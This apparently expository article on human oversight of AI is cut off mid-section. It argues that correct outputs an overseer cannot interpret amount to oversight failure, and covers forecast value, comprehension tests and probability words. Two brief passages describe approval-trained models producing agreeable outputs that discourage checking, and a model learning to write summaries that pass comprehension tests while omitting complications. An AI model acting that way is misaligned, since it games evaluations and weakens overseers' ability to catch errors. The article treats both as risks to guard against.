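# When accurate AI outputs that humans cannot interpret amount to an oversight failure

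## What oversight requires beyond a correct output

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system and can step in when something goes wrong. Laws and company policies rely on it mostly to guard against false or harmful outputs. Less attention goes to correct outputs that are useless because the person overseeing the system cannot understand them.

Suppose a water company uses an AI system to monitor its pumps, and the screen shows "failure risk 0.05" beside pump 7. The figure is the chance of failure per day, and it is accurate, since about one in twenty pumps given this figure fails within a day. The duty engineer can replace the pump now or leave it until the next service in thirty days. Company practice is to replace any pump that is more likely than not to fail before then. She reads 0.05 as the risk for the whole month, so she leaves the pump in place. If the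 daily risk holds steady, the chance that the pump fails within thirty days is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. She therefore made the wrong decision from a correct forecast, whether or not the pump fails.

The engineer here is the overseer, a person responsible for checking an AI system's outputs and able to accept, correct or stop them. Accuracy is how closely outputs match the truth. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time (meteorologists call this reliability). Usability is how well the intended overseer, in working conditions, can draw the right conclusion from an output and act on it. An analyst can compute accuracy and calibration from a file of forecasts and outcomes, but not usability, because it depends on who is reading.

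### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the decision at hand: what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
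- **Causal power** is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button confers none, and neither does a review that the organisation ignores by default.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Someone who has spent hours watching an uneventful fleet of self-driving cars may have lost it.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

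A wider group of researchers discussed the same conditions at a 2025 seminar, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

An overseer who cannot interpret an output lacks epistemic access. The engineer could order a new pump, was clear-headed and wanted the plant to run, but she lacked one fact, the period to which the number applied. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge, and they distinguish understanding how the system reaches its outputs from having inputs and outputs represented in a way that suits human readers. Discussions of "explainable AI" tend to conflate the two. The engineer would not have needed any account of the model's workings if the screen had shown the words "per day".

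In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide monitoring into finer steps. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. At the water company, the information was on the screen and the engineer saw it, so an audit that checked only whether forecasts reached the control room would find no problem.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If so, an organisation that appoints an overseer but supplies unreadable outputs weakens that person's responsibility for what follows, and may leave nobody answerable at the point of decision. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar problem, an illusion of control in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

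### Being right and being useful

Weather forecasting already distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) described three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement, quality is the match between the forecast and what happened, and value is the benefit decision makers get from using it. Brooks and Doswell (1996) observed that forecasters fully control only consistency. Value depends on how decision makers use the forecast.

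A high-quality forecast can have little value, and a forecast that scores poorly can still be useful. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but low in value. It also describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. That forecast would do poorly on most standard scores, but it could greatly help the person writing the public forecast. Murphy reported that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear and may not be monotonic if people ignore the many aspects of quality, which means that a forecast can improve on one score and serve its users worse.

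On this scheme, the pump forecast had quality, but its value was lost. Stewart, Pielke and Nath, who studied the use of weather information in snow removal, wrote that for a forecast to bring a benefit, it must be aimed at users' needs and arrive in time and in a form that suits the decision, and users must then work it into their choices. Standard estimates of forecast value skip most of these steps. *What is the true value of forecasts?* points out that traditional models assume hyperrational users who understand perfectly how well the forecasts perform. Such models set an upper limit on a forecast's value, but how much of that value real users get has to be measured.

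A simpler output is not always more usable. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy's judgement that ignoring uncertainty when communicating forecasts generally causes the largest possible loss of quality and value. A green light beside pump 7 would have been easy to read, but it would have misled every engineer on the rota.

### Five situations that a log cannot tell apart

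When an overseer fails to act well on an output, the records may contain little more than the output and the decision. Such failures may have quite different causes, which need different fixes.

| Situation | At the water company | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | The system shows 0.05 for a pump in perfect order | A better model, or a way to catch its errors |
| The output is right, but the overseer cannot interpret it | The engineer reads a daily risk as a monthly one | A different form |
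| The overseer understands it but distrusts it | She works out the 79% and dismisses it after a run of false alarms | A track record, or grounds she can check |
| The overseer understands it but lacks power or time | Only head office can order a pump, and it is closed | Authority, or an earlier warning |
| There is too much output to read | The line about pump 7 sits on page 40 of a nightly log | Selection and grouping |

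Overseers' own reports do not settle whether they were able to catch errors in an output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks, which the researchers had told participants covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem, participants readily spotted it.

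The success rate is a limited basis for generalizing, since it came from a small group in a laboratory and ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. More important here, confidence barely differed between participants who caught a defect and those who missed it. Some participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but misread it, so trouble with interpretation also causes harm when the output is wrong.

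Communication errors don't fit neatly into either of the first two rows of the table. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives them a separate category, which includes both an agent that completes all its analysis correctly but misstates the result and a response so long or repetitive that it becomes considerably harder to read. For an overseer who sees only the final answer, a misstated result is a wrong output even if the analysis behind it is correct, whereas an overlong response may be entirely correct.

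Distrust is harder to separate from incomprehension than the table suggests. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 240 language model responses to decision problems, mostly from maritime and military settings. Raters found the responses fairly plausible and actionable, but gave them much lower marks, 2.43 out of 5 on average, for showing the assumptions, sources or reasoning behind them. An overseer who declines to act on such a response may be showing good judgement. However, the raters agreed only weakly with one another, which is a reason to doubt any measure of interpretability that consists of asking people how clear an output looks.

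Oversight most clearly fails, however the output is worded, when the overseer lacks the power or time to act. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a system allows only a split second to override its decision.

An AI system can produce too much for an overseer to review, even when each line is clear. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, generate reasoning traces, plans, tool choices and exchanges between components faster than anyone can review them. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving human attention for decisions that need judgement and presenting related actions in one batch. AI laboratories now face a version of this problem with their own research.

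### A working test

None of these works gives a rule for when a correct but unreadable output counts as a failure of oversight, and when it is ordinary human error. The following test is this reference's own. An accurate output amounts to an oversight failure when all of these hold:

1. The output held information that should have changed the decision.
2. The overseer had the authority and the time to act on it.
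3. Competent overseers do not recover that information from the form given.
4. A feasible form would have conveyed it.

The requirement that the information should have changed the decision rules out the Sahara forecast. This requirement depends on what the output implied at the time, so the engineer's decision is still wrong if pump 7 survives the month, which would happen about one time in five. The requirement of authority and time rules out cases in which better wording would have changed nothing. Too much output can still meet the test, because length and placement are part of form. The forty-page log meets it if a one-page summary would have brought pump 7 to the engineer's notice.

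One engineer's mistake doesn't show how competent overseers generally read the display. If nineteen of her twenty trained colleagues correctly read 0.05 as a daily risk, the display is adequate and the company has a problem with training or staffing. If twelve of them misread it, the display is at fault. How many misreadings are too many depends on the stakes, and someone has to run a trial to find out how many occur.

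"Feasible" is the most contestable word in the test. Adding "79% chance of failure before next service" to a screen takes almost no work. Making a long technical argument readable might take months, or reduce accuracy if developers have to train the model differently. Some correct outputs may have no form that a person can absorb in time. Those outputs do not fail the test, but whoever chose to rely on the system under those conditions must still decide whether to act without understanding them.

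### The case for putting correctness first

Many people would answer yes to that last question, with serious reasons. Pilots trust altimeters they could not build, and doctors act on blood tests whose chemistry they could not reproduce. When lives are at stake, understanding can seem less important than accuracy. If an opaque system diagnosed 95 of every 100 patients correctly and a readable one diagnosed 85, insisting on the readable one would mean ten more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

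Human review can also make AI-based decisions less accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, summarizes research in which human involvement tends to have this effect, at least in tasks where the AI system surpasses human experts. In its hypothetical example, a tool called DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while the doctors reviewing it manage 80%. Among 100 patients, DocBot would be wrong about ten. If the reviewing doctor corrected five of those errors but overturned even six of the 90 correct diagnoses, an error rate of just under 7%, the review would do net harm.

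A stronger version of the view is that better alignment, meaning AI systems that reliably do what people intend, will make vigilant oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that users prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical, so training on human approval can reward outputs that discourage checking. This second objection is more durable because capabilities change quickly, but a better model will not stop tired reviewers from liking smooth prose.

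The comparison with instruments is a reason not to require overseers to know how a system works inside, but it generally doesn't weaken the case for outputs they can read. A pilot may be unable to explain an altimeter but can read one, because it shows height in familiar units and the pilot has learned how it fails and what to check it against. The comparison is a stronger argument against requiring readable outputs where no human decision comes between output and action. Nobody needs to read each output of an automatic brake, for example. Oversight then happens at what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer, where people follow performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Those people also need outputs they can interpret, though of another kind.

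Experiments could decide between the two views for each task. Researchers would run the same cases three ways: carrying out the AI output automatically, having overseers review it in its current form, and having overseers review the same information in a better form. They would then compare the resulting harm. The cases would need to include rare, severe errors and conditions unlike the training data, because review can help most there. If automatic action did at least as well as both kinds of review, correctness would be enough for that task. If overseers with the better form did best, the current form had been allowing harm that accuracy scores do not measure. Findings that human review lowers accuracy apply to the forms of output the reviewers saw, and a better form might change the result.

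## How to measure whether an overseer can use an output

To compare two forms of the same output, an organisation needs a score for how well people use each one. The five common kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are which form people prefer, how well they think they understood it, what they remember, how they do on a comprehension test, and how good their decisions are. A comprehension test requires the intended readers to show that they understood, not just say so.

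The water company engineer could have liked her display, called it clear and remembered the figure 0.05 an hour later, but still thought it was a monthly risk. Asking her "What is the chance that this pump fails before the next service?" would have exposed the mistake. Decisions are the most important thing to measure because they are what the output is for, but a bad decision alone does not show whether the overseer misread the output, distrusted it or could not act on it. A comprehension test helps to distinguish these causes, so a good evaluation measures both decisions and comprehension.

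### Why preferences and ratings mislead

In *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, 66% of 407 participants preferred a bar graph of stroke and death risks to an icon array, a grid of small figures coloured to show how many people are affected. Participants said the number printed above each bar was the key feature, so some may have preferred the number rather than the bars. Preferences also vary between studies. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, describes one study in which people rated pictographs lowest and another in which people were more satisfied with pictographs than with a four-option bar graph.

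Even a clear preference for one display may make little difference to what people do. In *The Effect of Alternative Graphical Displays*, a randomized trial, researchers showed people the benefit of antibiotics for a sore throat as bars or as faces. Only 14% liked the faces best or found them easiest, yet the two groups made similar decisions about seeing a doctor, given their own values. The faces may still have left people less settled in their decisions, since those who started with them were the most likely to drop a plan to see the doctor after seeing further information and all four of the trial's displays.

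Ratings of clarity also depend heavily on the rater. Nias and colleagues collected ratings of how well responses supported comprehension, and agreement among raters was only 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Comprehension tests are better, provided the answer key is sound. In *Presenting comparative study PRO results to clinicians and researchers*, experts read charts comparing treatments by patients' own reports of their health. The differences between treatments were not statistically significant, so the researchers counted "about the same" as the correct answer. Only 7% to 20% of readers gave it, depending on their profession and the type of chart, and the most common answer was the treatment with the better figures. This suggests that expert readers need testing too. But a non-significant difference does not show that two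 treatments are equal, so some of the "wrong" answers were defensible.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared what people liked with how well they decided. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, designed to be right about three times in four, gave 65 of the participants a recommendation with an explanation. For half the meals, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and for the other half it showed four similar meals.

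Most participants preferred the ingredient lists (63%) and trusted them more (65%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. But when the AI was wrong, which is largely when an overseer is needed, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. This gap was not visible in the overall average because most recommendations were correct, and on those the lists did about as well (81% against 78%).

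The participants were online workers making low-stakes judgements, and each saw only a few wrong recommendations, but the researchers got the same main results when they repeated the experiment. They also asked another 183 people to predict what the AI would decide, a common test of whether people understand a system. Accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation, and this time 62% preferred the similar meals. The prediction task therefore did not reveal the difference that mattered, and the preference was reversed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI's answer forces people to study its explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it. A comprehension test for overseers should therefore cover the situation they must judge as well as the system.

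### The share of value used

Decisions can be scored by what they cost. The share of value used is the part of an output's possible benefit that its actual reader obtains:

share of value used = (loss without the output − loss with the actual reader) / (loss without the output − loss with a perfect reader)

"Loss without the output" means the expected loss under the best fixed policy, such as always or never taking precautions. A perfect reader understands the output fully and takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

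Suppose an event happens on 10% of days. A calibrated forecast gives it a 40% chance on a fifth of days and a 2.5% chance on the rest, which averages 10%. Protection costs 20 and prevents all damage, while an unprotected event costs 100. Protection is therefore worth buying when the chance exceeds 20%.

Without the forecast, never protecting costs 0.10 × 100 = 10 a day on average, and always protecting costs 20, so the best fixed policy costs 10 a day. A perfect reader protects only on high-risk days, which costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 for protection and 0.8 × 0.025 × 100 = 2 for events on low-risk days, for a total of 6 a day. The forecast can therefore save at most 4 a day.

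| Reader | Protects on | Expected daily loss | Share of value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast | No days | 10 | 0% |
| Reads it perfectly | All high-risk days | 6 | 100% |
| Reacts too little | A quarter of high-risk days | 9 | 25% |
| Is alarmed by it | Every day | 20 | −250% |

The negative share means the alarmed reader would have done better with no forecast. Even a reader who protects on every high-risk day, but also on more than about 29% of low-risk days, does worse than someone who never looks at the forecast.

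Counting correct decisions would produce very different scores. The reader who reacts too little takes the right action on 85% of days, because doing nothing is right on all the low-risk days, but she obtains only a quarter of the forecast's value. Someone who ignores the forecast is right on 80% of days and obtains none of that value.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) published an earlier measure of this kind in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. They compare people's scores with those of an ideal reader of the display and an ideal decision maker who never sees it. They set the result to zero when people score lower than the decision maker who never sees the display, on the grounds that such scores alone cannot show that anyone learned anything from it. For oversight, it's better to keep the negative values, because an output that makes decisions worse is a different problem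 from one that people ignore.

Wu and colleagues also show why the comparison with no output matters. Researchers in an earlier experiment on bus arrival forecasts had reported how close people's decisions came to the best possible score. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the best fixed time would earn 92.1%, 90.1% and 96.4% of the maximum in the three scenarios. From these figures, a score of 95% of the maximum corresponds to about 37% of the possible gain over ignoring the display in the first scenario and about −39% in the third.

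Working out how well a perfect reader would do also shows when a format has left out the useful part of a forecast. In a worked example from the same paper, a manager must decide whether to salt a car park. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies from night to night, so the chance of frost does too. A display that gives only the expected temperature would not help even a perfect reader, because it shows the same number every night. The denominator of the share should therefore come from the fullest feasible form of the output, because otherwise a display that omits most of the information could score 100%.

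The share is only as reliable as the costs used to calculate it. If an unprotected event in the worked example cost 1,000 instead of 100, protection would be worthwhile even at a 2.5% chance. The "alarmed" reader would then be right to protect every day, and the forecast would add no value, so there would be no share to calculate. This forecast can improve decisions only if an unprotected event costs between 50 and 800. A hospital's managers, doctors and patients may assign quite different costs to a missed diagnosis, and they would then disagree about which display is better.

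One solution is to calculate the share across the whole range of payoffs that the parties consider reasonable. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general method, which checks whether one source of information is at least as valuable as another under every possible set of payoffs. If it is, the parties can choose between the sources without agreeing on payoffs. If the ranking changes with the payoffs, choosing a format partly means deciding whose losses count.

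### Misreading, over-reliance and under-reliance

A low share can mean that the overseer follows the AI system too often, too rarely, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate these problems. The method requires the person's own answer as well as the AI's, and examines how people choose when the two differ.

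The reliance level is the proportion of disagreements with the AI in which the person follows it. A person over-relies if their level is higher than that of an ideal decision maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues then calculate the best score anyone could achieve at the person's actual reliance level. Reliance loss is the gap between that score and the ideal decision maker's score. Discrimination loss is the gap between that score and the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

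Suppose an overseer and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 60 and the overseer in 40, and the details of each case are enough to show who is right. An ideal decision maker follows the AI 60 times and gets all 100 right. If the overseer also follows it 60 times but chooses the cases at random, she has the right reliance level but can expect only 52 correct answers (36 from following the AI and 16 from overruling it). That is worse than the 60 she would get by always accepting its answer, and her entire shortfall from 100 is discrimination loss. A colleague who follows the AI in 80 cases, including all 60 in which it is right, gets 80 correct, and her loss comes entirely from over-reliance.

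Telling people how accurate the AI is overall may correct how much they rely on it, but people who follow it in the wrong cases need outputs that show when it is likely to fail. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did over-rely, but this hurt their performance little compared with following the AI on the wrong questions.

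Discrimination loss can occur when people misread an output, but also when they understand the AI's answer and misjudge how good their own is. The framework therefore needs a comprehension test alongside it to isolate misreading. It fits best when the overseer has to choose between two answers. It fits less well when the output is a number, because people often settle on a value between the AI's and their own.

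Guo and colleagues (2025) reanalysed judgements from 5,524 people who tried to tell deepfake videos from genuine ones, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. They estimated how much useful information the judgements and predictions contained, as a percentage of what an ideal decision maker could draw from everything available. People's own judgements contained about 15%, and the AI's predictions about 65%. After people saw the predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone contained.

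These percentages describe what an ideal analyst could recover from people's judgements, not how well people scored. Someone who calls every genuine video fake and every fake video genuine is always wrong, but an analyst could reverse their answers and classify every video correctly. Participants therefore obtained at most the share of value these figures imply, and may have obtained less.

A better format has to be tested on real readers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a case's details and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision maker who already has both. It can only help people who cannot extract everything themselves. The same is true of "79% chance of failure before next service". An ideal reader would have worked that out from the daily risk, so calculations about ideal readers cannot show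 whether adding it helps.

Explanations may also help for reasons unrelated to their content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which some participants saw heatmaps highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction. These heatmaps raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with the prediction alone. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlapped. The AI was much better than people at this task, so anything that made them accept its answers more often would have improved their scores. A trial of a new format should therefore include a sham version.

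### Comprehension tests already in use

Regulators and standards bodies have long tested whether ordinary people can use safety information. Their methods were not designed for AI, but each has features worth borrowing.

| What is tested | Number of readers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine leaflets in the EU | 20, in two rounds of 10, after a small pilot | For each question, 16 of 20 find the information and show that they understand it |
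| Labels of non-prescription drugs in the US | No fixed number, often several hundred | Set in advance for each message, commonly 80% to 90% |
| Safety symbols under the US standard ANSI Z535.3 | At least 50 | 85% correct, with no more than 5% dangerous misreadings |

EU law requires medicine makers to consult patients on the leaflet in each package. Under the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline, an interviewer typically asks each participant 12 to 15 questions while the participant holds the leaflet. Participants must find the relevant passage and explain in their own words what they would do. The target is for 90% to find the information and 90% of those to understand it, so that about 81% do both. If participants struggle with a question, the makers revise the leaflet before the next round.

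A water company could run this test in a week by giving engineers the real screen and a set of invented situations, then asking which pump they would replace first and why. The test is good at catching gross failures, but twenty readers are too few to certify a display. If only 70% of all engineers could answer a given question, the display would still have about a 24% chance of passing on that question. Interviews may also make a format look better than it is. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while judging meals, the participants' preferences resembled those from the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations more closely.

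A leaflet's text is fixed, but a language model writes a new text each time, so a test of an AI system has to sample many outputs as well as many readers. The sample has to include long and unusual outputs, and the developer should repeat the test when the model changes. Whether readers can catch errors in such outputs is a separate question. It is related to checkability, the property that a weaker verifier accepts correct solutions and cannot be fooled into accepting wrong ones.

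In its 2010 guidance on non-prescription drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to rank the label's messages by importance and set a comprehension target for each before the study begins. "Do not use with blood thinners" needs a higher target than storage advice because misunderstanding it could kill someone. Companies commonly apply the target to the lower end of the confidence interval, which is much stricter than applying it to the average. With 400 readers, about 93% would have to answer correctly to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the public would. The studies also include people with limited literacy. When the FDA tested a model label for the overdose treatment naloxone, it recruited more than 700 people, including opioid users, their families and friends, and adolescents.

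An AI developer could set targets in the same way, with the highest targets for facts that would change an urgent decision. The least experienced people on the rota would take the place of readers with limited literacy. A regulator could use such results as evidence that a system meets the EU AI Act's requirement to make outputs interpretable. An AI laboratory could ask its own staff similar questions in an oral examination.

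An overseer who can use an output in a quiet test may not be able to use it when she is tired and handling other alarms. US drug regulation partly addresses a similar problem. Besides testing whether people understand a drug's label, the FDA may ask for a self-selection study, in which people decide whether the drug is right for them, and an actual-use study, in which they take it home. AI evaluators could similarly put test cases into an overseer's normal workload, with safeguards so that nobody acts on them, and record what she does. Substitutes for real readers are cheaper but less informative. In one demonstration, Guo, Ustun and Hullman used a language model to simulate human judgements about whether another model had learned from toxic comments. Such a simulation can help to discard bad formats early, but it can't establish that tired engineers will understand the remaining ones.

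Safety symbols are the closest match for the coloured lights and icons on a control panel. Testers show people a symbol, often with a picture of where it would appear, and ask what it means. An older international criterion, from ISO 3864, required 67% correct answers. The US standard sets a higher pass mark and also limits "critical confusions", answers that are the opposite of the intended meaning or would lead someone into danger. With 50 readers, 43 must be right and no more than two may make such a mistake. The limit on critical confusions is more useful for AI outputs, because a single pass mark treats all errors alike. An engineer who misreads a daily risk of 0.05 as the risk per eight-hour shift will overestimate the danger but still correctly replace the pump, while one who misreads it as a monthly risk will underestimate the danger and not replace it.

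If a test never changes, developers can design outputs specifically to pass it. A company that knows the questions can display those answers prominently and bury everything else. A developer could also train a language model on readers' test scores, and the model might learn to write summaries that make the expected questions easy to answer but omit whatever complicates them. Someone other than the developer should therefore write the questions, keep some of them secret and replace them regularly. The test should also include cases in which the AI is wrong. Otherwise, a format that merely persuades people to agree with the AI would get full marks.

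## "Likely" and "unlikely": probability words from analysts and language models

Giving the engineer at the water company a word instead of the number she misread might not have helped her. Words or phrases that stand for a chance, such as "likely" and "unlikely", are called verbal probabilities. They require no arithmetic, and language models use them freely, but a reader can recover the chance only if she and the writer attach roughly the same number to the word. Research going back to the 1960s shows that readers and writers often do not.

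In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year, and concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that worked on the text, described what followed in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind when they agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

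Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart. They first attached numbers to eleven phrases, but gave up because neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. The final version had five phrases: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted, and one complained of bogus precision. Kent dropped the idea of printing the chart in every estimate. He also noticed that a 30% chance of something important matters a great deal, but that an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "unlikely" will probably make it sound less worrying than intended.

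Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey from the same period, answered by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts put numbers on 41 expressions, and Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers lay within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts close to 70%, as did "unlikely", with 80% close to 20%. "Serious possibility" did not, because only about half of the analysts were within the range, and neither did "possibly", "might" or "believe". Intelligence staff shared a rough meaning for the plainest words, though a word could qualify with 30% of answers outside a 20-point range. Wark also suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not replied, so the real agreement may have been weaker.

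### Two official scales

Institutions have since tried to standardize the meanings. US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203. Authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) follow the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). The table compares the terms in the two documents.

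| US intelligence (ICD 203) | Chance | IPCC | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

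An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the US scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The difference would matter at the water company, where engineers replace any pump that is more likely than not to fail before its next service. They could decide from the US term, which covers only probabilities above 50%, but not from the IPCC term, which covers probabilities on both sides of 50%.

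Neither scale suits rare disasters. The US scale stops at 1%, and the IPCC's lowest term covers everything from 0 to 1%. That term applies equally to risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in 2 million, which the safety manager of a chemical plant would treat very differently.

Both documents go beyond listing probability words. ODNI's definition of accuracy includes whether the customer receives the message the analyst meant to send, which comes close to making usability a condition of being correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a probability range or a full distribution, without verbal terms, when authors have enough information to give one.

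### How readers interpret the official words

A scale helps only if readers know and apply it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors intended. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range next to each probability word. One saw the official range and the other saw a narrower one.

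Among readers without the table, only 8% gave a range for "likely" that lay entirely within the official one, and only 3% did so for "very likely". With the table one click away, the figures rose to 16% and 6%. This test is strict, since someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% to 80% fails it. But readers' best estimates also often fell outside the official ranges, and they erred towards the middle of the scale, so readers took strong statements to be weaker than intended. Half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, which might have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

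Readers understood the terms better when the numbers appeared in the sentence itself. A later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. According to a summary from Fordham University, most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, when the IPCC means over 90%. Printing numbers beside the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. But only a small minority had read "very likely" correctly from the word alone, so most readers may still have been wrong with the numbers added. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average, when the IPCC means less than 10%.

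Even a reader who translates a probability word into the correct number may act on it differently than on the number itself. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) recruited 200 people in the UK for *Words or Numbers?*, an experiment from Paderborn University. Each person drew five lottery tickets, which paid £2 if they won, and named the lowest price they would accept for each. A random offer then determined whether the ticket was sold, which gave people a reason to name their true price. Of the participants, 149 saw the chance of winning described by an IPCC phrase, and the other 51 saw it as a number.

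A ticket with a 75% chance of winning is worth 150 pence on average. People who saw the number asked for 154 pence, and people who saw "likely" asked for 140. Even those who took "likely" to mean 75% to 80% asked for about 23 pence less than people who saw the number, after adjustment for age, sex and numeracy. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. A reader who guesses that "likely" means 75% still can't be sure that the writer meant that.

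This result is tentative because the group that saw numbers was small and the simple comparisons between groups were significant only at the 10% level. Numbers also didn't always bring prices closer to a ticket's average value. For a ticket with a 50% chance of winning, worth 100 pence on average, people who saw the words asked for 109 pence and people who saw the number asked for 120. For a ticket with a 1% chance, worth 2 pence on average, both groups asked for about 75. Neither format gave people a realistic sense of a rare event, which is one reason researchers have tried other formats for small risks, such as natural frequencies.

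### When the event changes the word

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the chance people read into a probability word depends on the event it describes, whereas official scales assume that the word's value is fixed. People take the same word to mean a higher chance when the event is common than when it is rare. Between equally common events, they take it to mean a higher chance for the more serious one. In one experiment, participants took "possible" to mean a greater chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent. The review links this effect of seriousness to the way people deliver bad news, since speakers tend to hedge when the consequences are grave and listeners correct for it.

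These two effects can work in opposite directions. A burst water main is both rarer and worse than a blocked filter, so one engineer may read "possible burst" as more probable than "possible blockage", and another may read it as less probable. An engineer who assumes that the AI system is tactfully softening its message will overestimate the risk if it is not. A table of average meanings cannot remove these errors, because their size and direction depend on the event.

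### What language models mean, and what they do

A language model can misuse these words by taking them to mean different probabilities than people do, or by using them when its answers are right much more or less often than the words imply.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what number from 0 to 100 each of eleven expressions stood for, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times per expression and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. People tend to split between reading it as near 0 and near 50.

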